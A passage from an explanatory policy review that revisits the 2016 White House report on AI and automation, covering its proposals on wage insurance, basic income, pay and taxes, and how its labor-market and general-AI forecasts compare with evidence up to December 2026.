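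Access to wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years, but the effect faded to zero after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630. Most of the gain came from getting back to work sooner.

The researchers found no sign that wage insurance lowered pay or job quality, despite the worry that it pushes people into bad jobs. They also found that the government gained money overall, because it collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits.

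The result is much stronger evidence than anything available for the training proposal, but it may not carry over to a national program. It applies to workers around age 50, most of whom lost their jobs in mass layoffs. The younger workers in the comparison had to be in training to keep their extended unemployment benefits, which might have kept them out of work longer. The researchers' simulations suggest, however, that the generosity of those benefits does not explain the result. The program was also tiny, and Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), the same economists' summary for the New York Federal Reserve, warns that employers might offer lower wages if they knew many applicants had the subsidy.

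Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in 2022, so the country lost its existing wage insurance instead of expanding it. The White House staff had also suggested exploring whether the program should cover people displaced by automation. *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, makes nearly the same suggestion.

The old program is a poor model in one respect, because officials had to decide whether trade had caused each layoff. Hyman and colleagues note how much discretion officials needed to distinguish the effects of trade from those of automation. It would be no easier to distinguish the effects of AI from those of falling sales or earlier over-hiring. Insurance that covers layoffs regardless of cause avoids this problem, and the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for supporting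 people who lose a job for any reason. Equitable Growth (2026) adds that the old program failed to reach many of the workers it was meant to help, and recommends faster help on a scale that matches the disruption.

Wage insurance has gained supporters. Furman endorsed it in 2024, citing the new study. Third Way wants a federal program, and Brookings reports that the AI company Anthropic proposed some form of it in June 2026.

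### Basic income

The staff rejected the popular idea of a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Box 3 of the report, an excerpt from Furman's July 2016 speech, argues against replacing the existing safety net with it. Furman thought the problem would be that workers lacked the skills for the new jobs or couldn't find them, not that automation would make most people unemployable, so the government should help with training and job search. In his view, a basic income would mean "giving up on the possibility of workers' remaining employed."

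Supporters have a good answer to that last point. People keep a basic income when they take a job, whereas benefits for the poor usually shrink as earnings rise, so a basic income need not discourage work more than the system it replaces. Furman's argument also applies only to replacing other programs. Apart from the cost, it gives little reason to oppose a basic income paid on top of them.

The box cites a 2016 article by Elizabeth Rhodes, Matt Krisiloff and Sam Altman, who were then planning a trial of the idea. The research group that became OpenResearch ran the trial from 2020 to 2023. It gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. The people who received $1,000 worked on average one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and did not find noticeably better jobs.

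The large cash payment led few people to give up work, but it also did little to match people to good jobs, which Furman thought was the most important problem. The trial cannot settle whether cash should replace other benefits, because participants could still receive them. It was also temporary, and a permanent income might change people's plans more.

Furman has since moved somewhat toward redistribution. In the 2024 essay, he still puts jobs first but admits that economists don't know enough about creating good jobs to rely on that alone, whereas with redistribution "a dollar is a dollar." Some AI companies now talk about sharing ownership as well as income. Brookings describes an OpenAI paper on a public wealth fund and an Anthropic proposal for investment accounts for every American.

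### Pay, benefits and taxes

The report also proposed raising pay directly and taxing capital more heavily, in case AI shifted income from workers to owners. Most of these proposals needed Congress to act.

| Proposal | Position in 2016 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeships | Double the number within five years of 2014 | Both parties favor expansion, but apprenticeships were only 2% of training under the main federal law in 2023–24 |
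| Minimum wage | Raise the federal minimum, worth nearly a quarter less than in 1968 | Congress left it at $7.25 an hour through 2025 |
| Overtime | Extend overtime pay to 4.2 million more workers; a court had already blocked the rule | A judge struck the rule down in 2017, and a narrower one took effect in 2020 |
| Capital gains | Raise the top rate to 28% and tax gains on inherited assets | Congress had done neither by the end of 2025 |
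| Estate tax | Return to the stricter rules of 2009 | Tax laws in 2017 and 2025 exempted larger estates |
| Food aid and Medicaid | Strengthen both | Congress made deep cuts in 2025 |

The report also recommended stronger unions but did not propose a specific law. Just under 6 percent of private-sector workers now belong to a union, and Brookings reports that the workers most exposed to AI are the least likely to be members. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* recommends that Congress pass the PRO Act, which would make organizing easier, and consider industry-wide bargaining.

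### Whether policy can steer the technology

The staff wrote that public policy could help shape the direction of technological change as well as its effects, but their recommendations hardly address the direction. They proposed funding more AI research and helping people adapt to the results, without proposing any tax or rule to favor machines that assist workers over machines that replace them.

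In a 2024 essay, Furman defended leaving that out. He called it "entirely unrealistic" to make AI complement workers without replacing them, because even experts struggle to predict which inventions will do which. He argued that too many people and firms invent things for the government to redirect them all, and that trying would probably produce less technology rather than better. He concluded that policy should "mostly take technology as given" and rely on measures that researchers can test now.

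Daron Acemoglu, whose work on directed technical change the 2016 staff had cited, takes the opposite view. In a 2026 Brookings paper, he, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue that firms and AI developers underinvest in tools that extend what workers can do. They consider nine policy directions, including investment in health care and education, tax reform and antitrust enforcement.

Furman's objection is persuasive against rules that require officials to sort good AI from bad, but less so against tax reform. If a company pays less tax when it buys software than when it hires someone, the government is already influencing the choice, and it could remove that advantage without predicting anything. Governments also buy a lot of technology for schools and hospitals, and have to choose which kind.

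Some states are going further than either side of this argument did in 2016. In 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals, and New York legislators have proposed taxing companies that replace workers or denying those companies subsidies. Brookings calls measures like the Illinois ban "brakes," meant to give people time to adjust. The White House staff recommended no such measures because they wanted AI to arrive faster.

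## How the forecasts compare with events up to December 2026

Many of the forecasts in "Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy" had no date, so events can't easily prove them wrong. The report was more definite about which workers AI would affect first and how long machines would take to match people's general intelligence. Ten years later, language models have undermined the first forecast and made the second look less certain.

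### Drivers

Most of the 2.2 to 3.1 million driving jobs that the CEA considered threatened were in heavy trucking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.68 million heavy truck drivers in May 2015 and a little over 2 million in May 2024, an increase of more than a fifth. Counts of bus and taxi drivers are harder to compare because the bureau has changed those categories and its employer survey leaves out the self-employed.

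The CEA was judging what machines might eventually do, so a growing occupation can still be threatened. But automated trucks clearly had not caused large job losses by 2024, when they were barely in use. The company Aurora started commercial driverless runs between Dallas and Houston only in 2025.

Driverless taxis are further along, and Waymo's carry paying passengers in several American cities. Ride-sharing drivers, whose jobs the CEA thought the most replaceable, are among the first to face this competition. Many of them drive part-time, so they may lose fares and hours long before they are no longer counted as drivers.

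"Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy" also predicted that automation would probably affect drivers before housecleaners. A destination and a set of traffic rules are much more precise instructions than "clean the house." So far the predicted order has been right, but it is still unclear whether the estimate of threatened jobs was accurate.

### Exposure moved toward office and graduate work

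*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* said in 2016 that AI could not replicate "social or general intelligence, creativity, or human judgment." Many jobs that need those abilities also need a degree, so the report forecast that graduates would be fairly safe. But Box 2 mentioned that AI was already getting better at translation, basic writing and even composing music.

Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and generate text, changed which tasks machines could do. Unlike older software, they can draft a memo or write a program without step-by-step instructions. Much of the work graduates do consists of reading, writing and coding, and a computer can receive and return all of it electronically. Automating tasks such as cleaning a room or repairing a pipe still requires a capable robot.

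The report's claim about creativity no longer holds as a general rule. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported. The claim about judgment is harder to test because people use the word to mean many different things.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Future of Workforces* (2022), a joint report by the Council of Economic Advisers and the European Commission, came out days after ChatGPT. Its central point was that AI could automate nonroutine tasks and so disrupt the work of large new groups of people. In its annual economic report, the Council of Economic Advisers (2024) also considered the complexity of the work that AI might do. By that measure, about 10 percent of workers were highly vulnerable, mostly in lower-paid and less skilled jobs, according to Axios' *10% of workers are vulnerable to AI,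 advisers tell Biden* (2024).

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out the method in July of that year. The staff took 41 work activities from O\*NET, the database that Frey and Osborne had also used, and classed 16 as exposed to AI. They put the importance of every activity on a common scale and scored each occupation:

exposure = average importance of the 16 exposed activities − average importance of the other 25

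The top quarter of occupations by exposure score were classed as highly exposed and held 20 percent of employment. That share depends heavily on the cutoff, because the scores rise smoothly, with no natural break between exposed and unexposed jobs.

Exposure here means that AI could change a job, perhaps by making the worker more productive. To find the workers who might lose out, the staff classed a job as potentially vulnerable if it had high exposure and its exposed activities were of below-median difficulty. In architecture and engineering, 90 percent of workers were highly exposed but only 4 percent were also vulnerable. Vulnerable workers were most common in office support and transportation.

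In 2016, the estimated probability of automation fell steeply as pay rose. But in the 2024 analysis, exposure was highest in the third and fourth tenths of occupations by pay, where more than a third of workers were highly exposed. It was also fairly high in the top two tenths.

The staff still expected lower-paid workers to suffer most, but that conclusion rested on the assumption that difficult work is expensive to automate. It had some support, since the vulnerable occupations were already growing more slowly than other exposed ones, though the staff could not tell whether AI or older computer technology was responsible. The assumption becomes less reliable when models get better at difficult work every few months.

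*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026 by the Council of Economic Advisers in Trump's second administration, called the evidence on jobs "mixed". It cited Jevons' paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it. An AI that halved the working time needed to read a medical scan would increase the need for radiologists only if cheaper scans led hospitals to order more than twice as many. The paper noted that employment of radiologists was historically high, although people had once predicted that AI would replace them.

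The paradox shows that AI can raise employment in an exposed job, but it gives no reason to expect this in every exposed job. Employment rises only if savings reach customers as lower prices and customers then buy much more of the product. Lower prices would not lead many people to buy more tax returns, for example.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on what has happened since comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated a Stanford study they first released a year earlier. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model might do or speed up, then compared employment by age.

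They found no sign of widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10 percent in the other three. The study's headline number combines the two changes:

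0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

Young people lost access to jobs exposed to AI mostly because employers hired fewer of them. The rate at which young workers left those jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs. The 2016 report aimed instead to help people who had lost jobs, and its charts of the threat divided workers by pay and education but not by age. The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) had listed software developers among the workers AI would need. Early-career developers are now one of the best-known groups with falling employment, although employment of older developers has held steady or grown, according to SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute.

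Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge learned from books than knowledge gained from experience. Their evidence partly fits this explanation. Jobs fell for young workers where people mostly used the AI model Claude to do tasks for them, but not where they mostly used it to help with their own work. Occupations that depend on practical experience grew faster for older workers. But the link between book knowledge and slower job growth for young workers was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how many workers in each occupation had degrees.

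Education is the most serious problem for the whole study. This table compares how young workers' employment changed in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms that have been in the records since 2018.

| What the researchers adjusted for | Relative change, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
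| Share of college graduates | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

Interest rates rose in the same year that ChatGPT appeared, but the rise explains almost none of the gap. Adjusting for education halves the estimate. The smaller number is closer to the effect of AI if the pandemic damaged young graduates' schooling. But if AI is hurting graduates because it does what they learned in college, the adjustment removes part of that effect. It isn't clear from the data which explanation is right, though the gap also appears in occupations with few graduates, which is evidence that education doesn't explain all of it.

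The trend also began before ChatGPT. Exposed jobs gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed ones early in the pandemic, by mid-2020, and then lost about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall reversed the gain, but the decline continued for more than three years after that, so a return to normal can't account for all of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not estimated what AI caused.

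### Why other studies find nothing

On October 14, 2026, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, published an analysis that found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival either, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The two findings are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the Stanford sample, and about 57 percent of them had jobs in the two groups most exposed to AI in 2022. An 11 percent fall in employment among those exposed workers removes at most about 0.6 percent of all jobs over three and a half years, which ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree with Yale that AI has not caused broad job losses.

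*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the Stanford study because it covers much the same people. In the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households, unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. Nor did it rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

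Young people moving into other kinds of work may be part of the answer. In the Stanford sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 percent, because employment in less exposed jobs grew. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed. The payroll figures can't show whether individual people made that switch, but if they did, many may be earning less than they expected.

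The ADP customers in the Stanford study's sample are larger than typical firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey's margin of error ran from a 5.5-point gap to a small difference in the other direction, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the mismatch. Entry-level hiring in exposed jobs has probably weakened, but the study's figure of 19 percent looks too high for the country as a whole.

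Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* adds that results can depend on which measure of AI a researcher picks, and that occupations exposed to AI also differ from others in remote work, pandemic over-hiring and reliance on immigrants. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results with five other measures of exposure, which addresses the concern about the choice of measure better than the concern about other differences between occupations.

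### Unemployment and productivity

Unemployment was just under 5 percent when the White House published its report and 4.4 percent in December 2025. This is consistent with the staff's expectation that the economy could keep most people in work while technology changed. It is little evidence of how the economy would handle rapid automation, because that had not yet happened.

The staff also thought it "plausible" that productivity growth would pick up, and it has. Output per hour grew by about 2 percent a year between the end of 2019 and mid-2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is twice the rate the White House reported for the decade after 2005, though the two figures cover slightly different parts of the economy. AI can't explain all of the increase, since the period begins almost three years before ChatGPT was released.

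Past technologies took a long time to raise measured productivity. According to the January 2026 CEA report, much of the productivity gain of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. Forecasts of AI's eventual effect still range from about 1 percent of GDP to more than 45 percent. The CEA staff thought the lowest estimates were already too low, because AI investment had added to GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. But that investment would count toward GDP even if the data centers turned out to be useless, so it doesn't show how much AI will raise workers' output.

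### General AI by 2036

The covering letter's forecast that general AI was unlikely within 20 years covers the period to December 2036. The signers also expected machines to outperform people on "more and more tasks," which has happened.

Judging the longer forecast requires a definition of general AI, and there is no agreed one. Some definitions require a machine to do every intellectual task a person can, while others require only many of them. In January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers classed all existing AI as specialized. Its staff wrote that AI agents could not yet carry out substantial projects alone or fully replace even a remote executive assistant.

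That description was soon out of date. The same staff had noted that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks. The best public models could complete some tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate.

If that pace continued for even a few years, models could do projects that take people months. But METR's longest tasks have answers that a computer can check, unlike much paid work. Performance on long software projects is also weak evidence of skill with objects or people, which may or may not count, depending on the definition.

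Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060. The 2047 date is still compatible with the White House's forecast that such machines were unlikely by 2036. But the survey date moved 13 years in one year, so it is weak support for that forecast, and models have improved greatly since. The White House's 20-year forecast remains unsettled, and it looks much less secure than it did in 2016.

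### Furman on his own former staff

Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers in 2016, told Axios in October 2026 that, given the choice between 20 staff economists at the council and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems." After an outcry, he wrote in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people using AI could now do most of what the council's roughly 35 people did under him.

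As a junior staffer in the Clinton years, Furman tracked data, drafted reports and wrote short memos, and he thinks AI could do 95 percent of that work under senior direction. As CEA chair, he spent his time briefing the president, testifying to Congress and sitting in meetings, which AI could not do for him. He attributes the difference to the tasks rather than to talent. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, who spend more time building coalitions, may be safer from automation than senior economists at the CEA.

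Furman's view resembles Arntz and colleagues' focus on tasks instead of job titles, and it conflicts with the 2016 expectation that skill and education would protect people. But it is one well-informed person's opinion about an office he left almost ten years ago, and he has not run a council of ten. The closest he has to a test is a system that turned a short prompt into a 65-page economics paper in about six hours. He judged the paper below the standard of a mid-level journal.

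Irwin (2026) reported in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* that other former officials had already objected to Furman's October remark. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under Biden, said its analysis has to fit a president's agenda and even the day's travel, and that AI is bad at reading a room. Furman can accept most of this, because his ten people would still go to the meetings. The disagreement is over how much of the analysis depends on having attended them.

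Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, asked where senior economists would come from without junior jobs. Furman's staff had gone on to found research centers and run Treasury policy, and "no model does that," she wrote. This is a stronger objection, since Furman credits his junior years at the council with making him who he is. It is a reason to keep hiring people even if AI could do the work, and in his essay Furman treats whether AI should replace staff as a more important question than whether it could.

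Casey Mulligan, who served on Trump's first CEA, disputed the prediction about jobs. He had built AI tools in two federal offices and found that they then needed more economists, because faster and better research increased the demand for it. This is Jevons' paradox again, but here the evidence comes from offices that used the tools. However, two offices are a small sample, and a president's limited time to read memos limits the demand for research.
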